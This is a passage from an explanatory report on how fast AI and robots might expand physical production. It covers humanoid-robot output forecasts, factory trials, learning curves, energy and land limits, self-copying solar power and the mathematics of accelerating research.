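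Real investors would be less orderly than a planner who knows the future. Binder expects them to bid against everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so that prices of physical goods rise at first and idle factories start up again. Factory employment might even rise during the boom. Investors might also hesitate, and early projects could take longer than later ones. But the economy may already have shifted partly towards automation and capital goods by the time machines can do everything, which would shorten the transition. Binder does not quantify any of these effects.

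### Robot factories run by people

People have to build the first large robot factories because the robots to do it don't exist yet. Denain and Rivière, writing for the research institute Epoch AI in April 2026, estimated how fast robot production could grow from its 2025 level with ordinary human engineers, managers and workers.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
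| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The trend for humanoids is the least reliable, because it starts from a tiny base and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing rather than useful work. Still, it has roughly continued in 2026. The market research firm Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to Infox.ru's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026). Doubling every six months would mean 64,000 for the whole year, so manufacturers would have to ship about 26,000 in the last quarter to match that rate.

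Nobody has an exact count of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists 19,100 from one research firm, more than 22,000 from Counterpoint, and over 30,000 from a Chinese industry alliance that counted only Chinese makers. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports a still higher figure from another Chinese industry body. There is less doubt that most of the robots come from China, whose companies made more than 97% of them, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026).

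Denain and Rivière looked at earlier surges in demand, mostly in wartime, to estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work. The table gives the factor by which yearly output grew before and after each surge.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after |
|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× |
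| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× |

They conclude from the cases they consider most comparable that a surge multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Quadruped output now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a surge would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, doubling output every five to eight months. The multipliers for planes, tanks and shells fall within the range, but rubber's was higher and drones' was lower. Production rose in all six cases, so the sample doesn't show how often such an expansion fails. Governments in the Second World War could order car factories to make weapons, and even so the American rubber industry took four years to build from almost nothing. Robots that could replace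 most manual workers might attract far more money than any of these products did.

### Factories and gears

Robot output cannot rise far above its current trend until new factories open. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, one of the fastest-built large plants, took 168 days to construct, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking. Denain and Rivière think robot makers in China could match that pace with unlimited funding, whereas a new plant in most Western countries takes more than twice as long.

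Western companies can save time by converting car plants. Ford changed a plant in Louisville from petrol to electric vehicles in eight to ten months. Tesla has since done something similar in Fremont, California, to make its humanoid robot, Optimus. Elon Musk announced early in 2026 that Tesla would replace two car models there with robots, and the company reported in October that production had begun (易, 2026, *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*).

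A factory can take a long time to reach full output after it opens. Tesla designed its Fremont line to build a million robots a year, or about 20,000 a week. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the line was building several hundred a week in September, while the robots' hands broke and suppliers fell behind. Musk said in October that 20,000 a week was at least a year away, because the robot has about 10,000 parts and the scarcest one limits output. The American robot maker Figure has shown that its line can build one robot an hour, but it first had to check and approve hundreds of suppliers to get enough good parts.

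Workers and floor space look like smaller obstacles. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory, 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. The floor space estimate is uncertain because it is based on a single factory, run by Agility, which makes 150 to 500 robots a year and aims for 10,000. The calculation assumes that the factory will reach 60% of that target.

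Precision reducers are the component in shortest supply. A reducer is a set of gears between a motor and a joint that trades speed for turning force, so that a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A typical humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers. The design that Denain and Rivière use needs six planetary reducers, which suit load-bearing joints such as the hips, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers each year, so either type would limit output to 500,000 humanoids a year even if robot makers bought the entire supply. Torque sensors would run out at 1.25 million robots and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far from limiting production.

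Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips because they don't need clean rooms or nanometre precision. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to quadruple by 2030 without any surge and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. The main complication is that dexterous hands like Tesla's contain dozens of actuators and could triple the number of reducers in each robot, although simpler grippers would be enough for much warehouse work.

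The forecast for humanoids assumes that demand surges at the end of 2027, when output has reached about 200,000 a year. Growth at wartime rates would raise output to 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. Denain and Rivière lower this estimate to account for factories and gears, since companies would spend much of 2028 building capacity. They consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck. The upper figures depend heavily on the gear estimate. Today's gear supply is enough for 500,000 robots a year, and 10 to 30 times that supply would be enough for 5 to 15 million. If each robot needed three times as many reducers, the same supply would support only 1.7 to 5 million. A later surge in demand would also push back the dates.

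### How the two estimates fit together

The two studies roughly agree about the first few years. If humanoid output grew at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year to 10 million over three years, manufacturers would have built about 7.5 million robots by then. If output doubled again over the fourth year, the total would reach about 22 million. Binder's model, at emergency use and without construction waits, passes 20 million robots at around the same time. Binder cites Epoch AI's figures as a check on this part of the model.

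The match holds only at the top of the plausible range. If output reached only 3 million a year after three years, the four-year total would be about 7 million. Binder's robots are also all in the United States, whereas Denain and Rivière estimate production for the whole world. Chinese companies account for nearly all of today's humanoid shipments. An American transition at Binder's speed would need either a much larger domestic robot industry or many imported robots, which the model excludes by holding net trade constant.

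After the first few years the estimates diverge, because Denain and Rivière leave out robots that build robots. Binder's model includes them, and its robot population reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth year. The studies also differ on the main shortage. A table of 71 industries counts makers of reducers, a kind of gear, as part of the machinery sector, so it cannot show a shortage of reducers, and electricity becomes the bottleneck. A few million robots would put little strain on the power supply, so gears would run short first and electricity later, once the whole economy was growing.

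### AI managers and human hands

Before robots can do most physical work, AI may direct the people who do it. In Davidson and Hadshar's study for Forethought, workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would watch and advise them as they worked, look for better ways to run the factory, and coordinate large projects. This could begin quickly because it needs no new machines, though workers and regulators might resist such close monitoring.

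Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate the total gain in physical output at about tenfold. They multiply a twofold gain from better workers, a threefold gain from better-run organisations, and a twofold gain from office workers moving into manual jobs after AI takes over their old ones. The first figure comes from studies in which the very best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The second comes from research on firms two standard deviations above the mean, which are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average firm.

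The threefold gain from organisations looks too high. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3 Going Faster*, Binder cites official American statistics showing that a plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more per unit of input than the average plant in its industry. Binder also cites research by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who traced about a third of the spread between plants to management, research, computing and workers' education. The rest reflects pricing, location and measurement error, which better management would not remove. Closing a third of the 50% gap would raise output per unit of input by about 17%. The true gain could be larger, because Davidson and Hadshar chose rarer and better firms as their benchmark and AI might manage a plant better than anyone does now. But much of the difference between firms comes from things that others cannot copy.

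Multiplying the factors also ignores the shortage of equipment. Twice as many workers, each twice as effective, amount to four times as much labour. In the standard growth equation, where labour's share is two thirds, that raises output only 2.5-fold if the stock of machines stays the same. With the 17% gain from better management, the total is about threefold. Night shifts would raise this somewhat by running the same machines for more hours. Energy is also a limit. In Binder's model, even a fully automated economy needs more than two years to double its electricity supply, so a tenfold rise in output before robots arrive would require factories to use far less power for each product.

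Even a threefold productivity gain from AI could bring the first millions of robots sooner than Denain and Rivière estimate, if it came in areas such as gear manufacturing and construction. Their estimate assumes ordinary management throughout.

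## How much physical work can robots do now?

A doubling time of about a year assumes full automation, and at the end of 2026 machines are far from that. The world's factories use about 5 million robots, most of which repeat a programmed motion. Newer AI-controlled robots can learn to sort loose parts on a real production line, but they often fail at jobs that need dexterity. A few factories run with almost nobody on the floor, though people still maintain the machines and work in the plants that supply the parts.

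### Robots already in factories

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body, publishes the standard count of industrial robots, most of them arms that weld, paint or move parts. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, the number in use rose 9% in 2025 to 5 million. At that rate it doubles about every eight years. Factories installed 603,000 new robots that year, compared with 254,000 in 2015, according to Popa (2026), *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*. The number in use grew by only about 410,000, so nearly a third of the new robots made up for retired ones.

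| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% | 59% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% | 6% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% | 6% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% | 5% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% | 4% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% | 2% |

China installed nine times as many robots as the United States. Its electronics makers bought the most, but purchases by its metal and machinery firms grew faster, rising 44% to 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). That is more robots than all industries in the United States and Japan combined installed. Robots in metal and machinery firms also matter more for an automation feedback loop than robots in phone factories do, because an economy needs metals and machinery to make more machines.

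The IFR expects annual robot installations to keep growing at an ordinary pace, from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. It represents robot makers, among others, so it has little reason to underestimate demand.

These figures give the number of machines, not the share of work they do. Google DeepMind's Carolina Parada (2026) writes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that most robots still follow a program or a remote human operator through a narrow, repetitive sequence. An arm programmed only to weld one seam, for example, cannot pick up a dropped bolt.

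### A trial on a Mercedes production line

DeepMind is trying to make robots more adaptable with models that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls the latest model, released in November 2026, the company's most capable yet. DeepMind tested it at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany on Apollo 2, a humanoid robot made by the American company Apptronik. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts, in the order the production line needed them, and put each in the right container. One model kept track of the job while another moved the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) reports a 96% success rate and describes the project as a proof of concept.

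Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of additional training had improved the model considerably and that it lost little of its performance on the real line, according to *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型* (宋, 2026). But DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many trials it ran or how fast the line was moving, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The number of trials matters because a success rate based on only a few is imprecise. If the robot succeeded in 24 out of 25 attempts, or 96%, its true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80%, whereas the same result over 1,000 attempts would almost certainly put the true rate between 94% and 98%.

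Even a true rate of 96% may not be enough for a robot to work alone. Suppose the figure applies to each bracket and the robot picks one every ten seconds. It would fail about 14 times an hour, or 115 times in an eight-hour shift, and a third of all ten-bracket kits would contain a mistake. If the robot can detect a mistake and try again, it loses a few seconds each time. If a person has to spend a minute fixing each mistake, one person can look after about four robots. That isn't full automation, but it would still save most of the labour, and a carmaker might be very happy with it.

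The trial also covered a fairly simple part of car making. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that DeepMind said automating this work could give technicians more time for complex assembly.

### Harder and less familiar tasks

DeepMind's results for the previous model, released in July 2026, show how much success varies by task. The table gives scores for Apollo robots, taken from Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. The robots used one type of hand for picking things up and a more dexterous one for the other tasks.

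| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Picking up objects from a shelf | 76% |
| Picking up objects from a table | 68% |
| Picking up objects from the floor | 46% |
| Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Ziplock bag task | 40% |
| Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Dustpan task | 32% |

The gap between the two light-bulb tasks matters because screwing a bulb in means lining up a thread, which assembly workers do all day with bolts. In laboratory tests of more than 200 tasks, the November model raised success rates by 30% to 100% over earlier models and worked 20% to 30% faster. If success at screwing in a bulb doubled, it would reach 72%, a big gain for four months but still far too low for an assembly line. According to the July announcement, the robots also needed to move faster, and the tasks it described lasted several minutes, not a whole shift.

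Progress has surprised some experts. In the Scientific American interview *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a roboticist describes devising tasks meant to be beyond current machines, then seeing robots do them within months. He had expected that robots would need to sense force to insert a key or spread peanut butter, but the company Physical Intelligence got robots to do both with cameras alone by training them on more demonstrations.

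Those demonstrations are also a limitation, because somebody typically has to steer the robot through a task hundreds of times before a model can learn it. This takes little effort per robot if thousands of robots will repeat the job, since the company can copy the trained model to all of them. It takes much more effort for work that differs every time, such as finding out why a pump has failed.

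General-purpose language models might help robots with unfamiliar work, because they already have a great deal of knowledge about machines such as pumps. How well they can control a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect them to it. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* found in experiments that language models mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints directly. They do much better when they supervise a separate controller that handles movement, and newer models are improving quickly. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay on connecting language models to robots, points out that the models also think slowly and that internet connections add further delay between commands, but it predicts that engineers will overcome both problems. For now, language models are better suited to deciding what a robot should do next than to controlling quick reactions, such as catching a slipping object.

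### Factories with almost nobody in them

For suitable products, manufacturers can already run a factory with almost no one on the floor. At a Philips plant in Drachten, in the Netherlands, 128 robot arms assembled electric shavers around the clock. John Markoff visited for the *New York Times* and reported in *Skilled Work, Without the Worker* (2012) that the plant had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a sister plant in China that assembled shavers by hand. The Drachten workers supervised the arms and checked quality.

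A more recent example is the phone factory that the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened in Beijing in 2024. Xiaomi says the plant can make phones day and night with the lights off, at a rate of about 10 million a year. Technicians maintain the equipment, and the chips and screens come from other companies' factories.

Both plants make millions of small, standardised products, so engineers can design a machine for each step and spread the cost over all of them. Few of the goods in an industrial explosion would be like that. Power stations, furnaces and factory buildings are large, and each one differs from the last.

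### Robots that make robots

Robots have been building robots for more than twenty years. In *Fade to Black* (2003), Christopher Null and Brian Caulfield described a factory run by the Japanese company FANUC where robots assembled about 50 robots a day and could work unsupervised for up to 30 days. At that rate, the factory would produce about 18,000 robots a year.

FANUC's factory did not cause runaway growth, partly because FANUC makes only as many robots as customers order, and partly because the factory automated one stage of a long supply chain. FANUC buys precision reducers, the gears now in short supply for humanoids, from specialist manufacturers. Other companies use human workers to make the bearings and chips, smelt the metal and put up the buildings. NASA's 1980 study examined whether a lunar factory could make every part it contained. FANUC's factory falls far short of that, even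 though robots did much of the work inside it.

Makers of humanoid robots want their robots to help build more robots. In February 2025, Apptronik and the contract manufacturer Jabil announced that newly built Apollo robots would work in Jabil's factories before going to customers, with the aim that they would eventually help build other Apollos. The planned jobs included inspection, delivering parts to the line and kitting, the bracket-sorting job that Apollo 2 later did for Mercedes. Figure announced a similar plan for its own production line a month later. These plans would automate some final assembly work but leave the supply chain behind it unchanged.

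### Tesla's retreat from automation

Tesla tried to automate much more of car assembly than its rivals when it launched the Model 3. It planned to make 5,000 a week by the end of 2017 but didn't reach that rate until the middle of 2018, after removing some of the machines and adding an assembly line in a large tent, where people did more of the work. In April 2018, Elon Musk wrote that "humans are underrated" and called the excessive automation his mistake.

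Some of the trouble came from objects that robots handled badly. Tesla built a machine to lay fibreglass mats on battery packs, but it kept failing to pick them up. Musk told investors that human hands are far better at picking up pieces of fluff. That March, analysts at the research firm Bernstein had said that robots tighten bolts very consistently but, unlike people, don't detect a crooked thread or a faulty seal. Newer AI control addresses this weakness, since a model that has learned from cameras and demonstrations can adjust to a part that lies at an odd angle. The bulb and rubbish-bag scores suggest that the problem is smaller than in 2018 but not solved.

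Tesla also had a complicated network of conveyor belts that never worked properly, and Musk had it torn out. Long automated lines are fragile because small failure rates compound. If a line has 100 machines that each work 99% of the time, and any stoppage halts the line, it runs only 37% of the time. If each machine works 99.9% of the time, the line runs 90% of the time. Robots that recover from their own errors would help, and so would mobile robots that can take over from a broken machine. But much of the lost time comes from mechanical faults, and better control does not prevent a gearbox from wearing out. Tesla's humanoid line had this problem in 2026, when the robots' hands kept breaking.

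The mats turned out to be unnecessary. Musk said in a 2021 interview with Tim Dodd of the channel Everyday Astronaut that the battery team thought the mats were there to reduce noise, while the noise team thought they were for fire safety. Recordings from cars with and without them sounded the same, so Tesla dropped them. A more dexterous robot would only have installed mats the cars didn't need. Flexible robots make such mistakes easier to correct, because retraining one for a new job may take weeks, while replacing a purpose-built machine takes much longer. Deciding which steps a factory needs is engineering work, and AI may get good at that sooner than at handling material like the mats.

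### The links that remain

Most of this evidence comes from indoor work on objects within a robot's reach. Such work makes up a good part of manufacturing but little of construction, which would produce almost a fifth of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. None of the tests involved wiring a building, relining a furnace or repairing another robot on site. These jobs combine most of what is difficult for current robots, including awkward spaces, unfamiliar faults and hours of work in which an early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

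The record is therefore strong evidence that robots can't fully automate physical work today, but only weak evidence about when they might. A robot that learns to sort brackets in a few weeks could learn many other factory jobs at a similar pace, and the gains between July and November 2026 were large. But the loop needs robots that can do the whole chain of work with little help, and we can't tell from a 96% success rate on one task how long the last few per cent will take. How much growth is possible while people still do the remaining jobs depends on how easily an economy can rely less on those jobs.

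## How much faster could the physical loop become as technology improves?

If machines could do every job, an industry that doubled in about a year would probably start doubling faster. Binder expects AI minds to far outnumber human ones within a few doublings and to transform how things are made. Even without new inventions, better use of existing methods could cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. A solar power system designed for rapid copying could in principle double in two or three weeks, but nobody has shown that robots, chips and machine tools could double that fast.

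### Learning by making

An experience curve is the observed pattern that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 once manufacturers have built a million, and the cost falls by 20% per doubling. The robot would then cost $80,000 after two million and $64,000 after four million.

If a machine takes half as much work and material to make, the existing machines can build twice as many in a year. That doubles A in the equation Y = AK and roughly doubles the growth rate. A larger stock of machines also brings more experience, which reduces the work and material needed for the next machines, so growth becomes superexponential.

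Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy data for robots, so their study for Forethought uses learning rates from other industries. The last column gives each rate as a percentage.

| Industry | Doublings of production that halve the cost | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1–10 | 7–50% |
| Hardware | 1–2.5 | 24–50% |
| Energy | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Other, mostly electrical | 2–5 | 13–29% |
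| Agriculture | 2–10 | 7–29% |
| Whole economy | 3 | 21% |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 | 97% |
| Robots, according to ARK Invest | 1 | 50% |

Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. Some of the evidence is weak. ARK Invest, an investment firm, did not publish the data behind its robot figure. The rates for agriculture, chips and the whole economy come from studies that measured cumulative research spending instead of units produced. To use those rates, Davidson and Hadshar have to assume that total robot research doubles whenever the number of robots does. Production and time also usually rise together, so it is hard to tell how much of a fall in cost came from making more units and how much from years of research. An industry that doubled every few months would have much less time for research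 between doublings.

### Where the arithmetic leads

Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + 0.375 + … = 6 years

| Doublings so far | Size of the stock | Time elapsed | Time for the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 12 months |
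| 3 | 8 | 3 years | 6 months |
| 6 | 64 | 4.5 years | 3 months |
| 9 | 512 | 5.3 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 12 | 4,096 | 5.6 years | 3.3 weeks |
| 15 | 32,768 | 5.8 years | 11 days |

If the growth rate doubles after every n doublings, the series adds up to 2n years, which is two years when n is one and ten years when n is five. When n is three, the total is six years, but it falls to 4.8 if growth speeds up a little with each doubling instead of jumping after every third.

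Taken literally, the series ends with an infinite stock. That is impossible, so at least one assumption must fail before then. One assumption is that everything gets cheaper together. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* estimates that even free robots and computing would speed growth up only slightly. For growth to double, factories, machine tools and power stations must also become cheaper. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that any equipment with a slower experience curve could hold back the rest.

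Waiting times also matter more as growth speeds up. If new equipment takes τ years to enter service, growth g satisfies

g = A e^(−gτ)

With a wait of three months, an A of 1 gives growth of 0.82 a year, or a doubling time of ten months. Making everything ten times cheaper raises A to 10, but growth rises less than fivefold and the doubling time falls to about nine weeks. Another tenfold fall in cost cuts the doubling time to about four weeks, so a hundredfold fall in total makes growth only 12 times as fast. To grow much faster than that, the industry would have to shorten the wait itself, and some waits have physical causes, such as the time concrete takes to set.

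### How much room Earth has

Davidson and Hadshar expect energy to ultimately limit the number of robots. They calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could run 10^14 humanoid robots, if each used 100 watts, as a human body does. People had built fewer than 100,000 humanoids when they wrote, which leaves room for a billionfold increase, or 30 doublings. They estimate that the doubling time at the end of that expansion would be a few days, a few hours, or less than a second, depending on the learning rate. They take these estimates as support for doubling times of days or weeks. But no factory could copy itself in under a second, so a method that allows such a result is a poor guide to where the acceleration stops.

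Counting from today's tiny stock of humanoids also exaggerates how much learning remains for the rest of industry, which is already large. By Binder's figures, covering all the world's land with solar panels would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times the roughly 18 terawatts that people use now. Energy use could therefore double a little over eight times before the land ran out. If costs halved with every three doublings, the doubling time would fall from a year to seven or eight weeks over that period. More efficient machines would leave room for more doublings, and faster learning would shorten each one.

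Nuclear power needs far less land, but it heats the planet. Davidson and Hadshar point out that Earth would become uninhabitable if people generated much more energy than the planet receives from the Sun. Growth beyond that would have to move into space. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that chip production could grow about 100,000-fold using energy captured on Earth, and roughly another billionfold with solar power from space.

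### Better methods without new inventions

Today's factories suit an economy where workers are expensive and borrowing is cheap. Binder's central estimate is that a robot economy that reinvested everything could grow at a rate of between 1 and 2 per year if it changed its methods but used only present or past technology. The table assumes that plants run day and night and that robots build as quickly as the fastest projects today. It leaves out the rising cost of mining, so it starts from a higher growth rate than the earlier estimate of 0.59.

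| Production methods | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present methods | 0.68 | 12 months |
| Without what exists only for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
| Also with better management, short-lived equipment and more robot labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Cheapest methods since 1947 for the most comparable goods, without what exists only for human workers | 1.12 | 7 months |
| Cheapest methods since 1947 for all comparable goods, with better management and short-lived equipment too | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

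Binder is most confident about the second row. Without human workers, firms need no offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. Most of the saving comes from office and commercial buildings.

The gain from using short-lived equipment is less certain. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years would still be running after the economy had grown a billionfold, when its output would hardly matter. A cheaper machine that wore out sooner would be a better investment. But the savings are limited because foundations must still bear their load and cables must still carry their current. The upper growth figures depend on the AI model Claude's estimates of how much cheaper each kind of equipment could be, and no measurements support those estimates.

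Firms would also use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of today's wage. In Binder's calculation, half of all industries cut the equipment they need per unit of output by more than half. The calculation relies on studies of how firms respond to small changes in wages, so it may not hold for such a large one. Running every plant as well as the best ones would add less, because much of the benefit would come from saving labour, which would already be cheap.

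The idea of reviving old methods comes from historical data. With free labour, the American economy of 1947 could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Since 1947, manufacturers have mostly replaced workers with machinery, which raises output per worker but requires more capital per ton of steel. A steel mill with fifty workers and simple equipment makes more sense again once the workers are cheap robots.

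Binder found 97 goods that were similar enough to compare across the decades, and a computer program picked the cheapest method for making each from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. The robots and computers always came from 2017. The methods for heavy materials came mostly from the oldest years, and those for machinery mostly from 1987. The comparison is most reliable for goods such as electricity and aluminium, which statisticians can count in physical units. For most machinery, Binder had to compare sales adjusted for inflation, which may miss improvements in quality. The old plants were also dirtier and more dangerous, though the danger would matter less if no people worked in them.

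All these changes are one-time gains. Binder doubts that existing or past methods could push growth much higher, so a doubling time of weeks would require new technology.

### A power supply that copies itself

Building a power supply takes energy. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it generates that much energy in ten days. An economy powered by such panels could not double in less than about seven days (0.69 × 10), even if nothing else slowed its growth.

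Binder extended this reasoning to other industries. The next table gives each industry's payback time, which is how long its equipment takes to make as much of the industry's product as is needed to replace that equipment, including the amount suppliers use. For steel, that means counting the steel in the mills, in the machines that built the mills, and so on.

| Industry | Payback time with present energy sources | Payback time with solar electricity |
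|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 572 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Doubling time of the whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

The whole economy doubles more slowly than most of these payback times suggest, because each industry needs the others' products as well as its own. In the solar economy, electricity clearly limits growth the most. With present energy sources, no single industry limits growth as much, and making energy free would raise the growth rate only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year.

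Solar panels take a long time to generate as much energy as was used to make them, partly because manufacturers build them to survive 25 years outdoors. Binder designed a system to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots roll out over the ground and pin down with steel staples. It absorbs light with two very thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal. Batteries made mostly from iron ore store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it 1,000 kilometres. If making the materials takes as much energy as it does today, the system needs about ten days to generate the energy used to build it, compared with around a year for current silicon panels. If manufacturers could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows, it would need about three days.

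The factories that make the system take energy to build as well. Adding them gives the equation

g (10.4 + 154g) = 1

where g is growth per day. The 10.4 is the payback time in days without the factories. The 154 represents the energy in the smelters, workshops and vehicles, which counts for more when growth is fast because each factory has had less time to produce anything. The solution is g = 0.054, a doubling time of 13 days. Time spent processing materials and building factories raises it to 16 days. In four versions of the design, with and without batteries and long power lines, the doubling time stays between about ten days and a month even if every step in the supply chain adds up to 12 days of transport.

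These figures are limits set by energy, and the economy as a whole could grow much more slowly. The design assumes decades of engineering progress. Its battery needs a catalyst that lasts a year, but researchers have demonstrated the material for only hundreds of hours. At about 100 terawatts, the panels would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves hold, although seawater contains more iodine and other designs might avoid caesium. Binder also thinks robots, vehicles and chips could hold growth back more than energy does, because they have longer supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics.

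### Flies, rats and very small machines

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a rough upper limit on the speed of growth. Some bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build anything complicated. Fruit flies have brains and can double their numbers in days. Rats are stronger and more capable, and can double in about six weeks.

This shows that physics allows complicated things with brains to copy themselves quickly, but not that machines which copy themselves that fast could also make turbines, chips and steel. Flies and rats also rely on other organisms to make the proteins and vitamins they eat, much as von Neumann's imaginary machine picked finished components out of its sea of parts. Algae come closer to building themselves from raw materials, and the fastest double in a couple of hours, but Binder notes that they can't generate electricity or send energy over long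 distances.

The answer also depends largely on which animal is chosen, since elephant populations take a decade or more to double. In Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho accept that fruit flies prove physical things can double very fast, but consider the comparison with AI weak evidence.

Making machines smaller could also speed up production. If a machine tool is a fifth of the usual size in each dimension and its parts move at the usual speed, each movement takes a fifth of the time. The tool can then make its own weight in products five times as fast, though each product weighs 125 times less. An engineer who commented on Binder's work used this reasoning, along with round-the-clock operation and shorter-lived equipment, to reduce the estimated doubling time of a machine shop from a year to about five weeks. Ovens and electric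 motors don't benefit in the same way. A miniature economy would also eventually have to build larger machines, because people need full-sized houses and power lines.

Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to end in nanotechnology, with atomic-scale machines that build a wide range of structures. Such machines would still need energy. Binder calculates that if they stored power overnight and sent it across a country, they would have much the same energy requirements as the solar design and take weeks to double. If they did everything locally, energy requirements alone would not rule out doubling in several days.

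### How long the inventions would take

None of these limits includes the time needed to develop the technology. Denain and Ho argue that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become but have rarely considered how difficult particular technologies would be to build. Binder's solar system is the only public work they could think of that combines a detailed engineering design with assumptions about AI labour. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast episode with Davidson and MacAskill, estimates that the industrial explosion gets about 1% as much attention as the intelligence explosion.

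Denain and Ho propose that researchers choose a technology, specify how many AI workers there are and what they can do, and then estimate the time and resources needed to develop it. They point out that such engineering studies have sometimes been right long in advance. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there. They acknowledge that they chose successful examples, and even a correct calculation of this kind doesn't show when the technology will arrive. For a robot factory that doubles in weeks, the estimate would have to include failed prototypes and durability tests as well as the final design. A billion AI engineers could run many tests at once, but they would still have to wait a year to learn whether a battery lasts a year, unless they found a reliable way to speed up its ageing.

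## When does automating research make growth accelerate without limit?

A larger research workforce, human or artificial, improves technology faster, but in most fields each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Automated research makes growth accelerate without limit only if the supply of AI researchers grows faster than the difficulty of their work. In software, these two rates are so close that estimates disagree about which is faster. If AI also improves chips and raises the economic output that pays for them, modest automation could be enough, but that result depends heavily on one historical estimate for chip research.

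### One technology that improves itself

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. Suppose it improves at the rate

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by S gives the percentage growth rate, S^(−β). If β is zero, growth is steady. If β is positive, growth slows as S gets larger. If β is negative, growth speeds up and S becomes infinite at a definite date. In the table, S starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 1 per year.

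| Years | S if β = 0.5 | S if β = 0 | S if β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |

Automating research does not by itself make β negative. To see why, separate the research effort, R, from the difficulty of the work:

dS/dt = R × S^(1−β_S)

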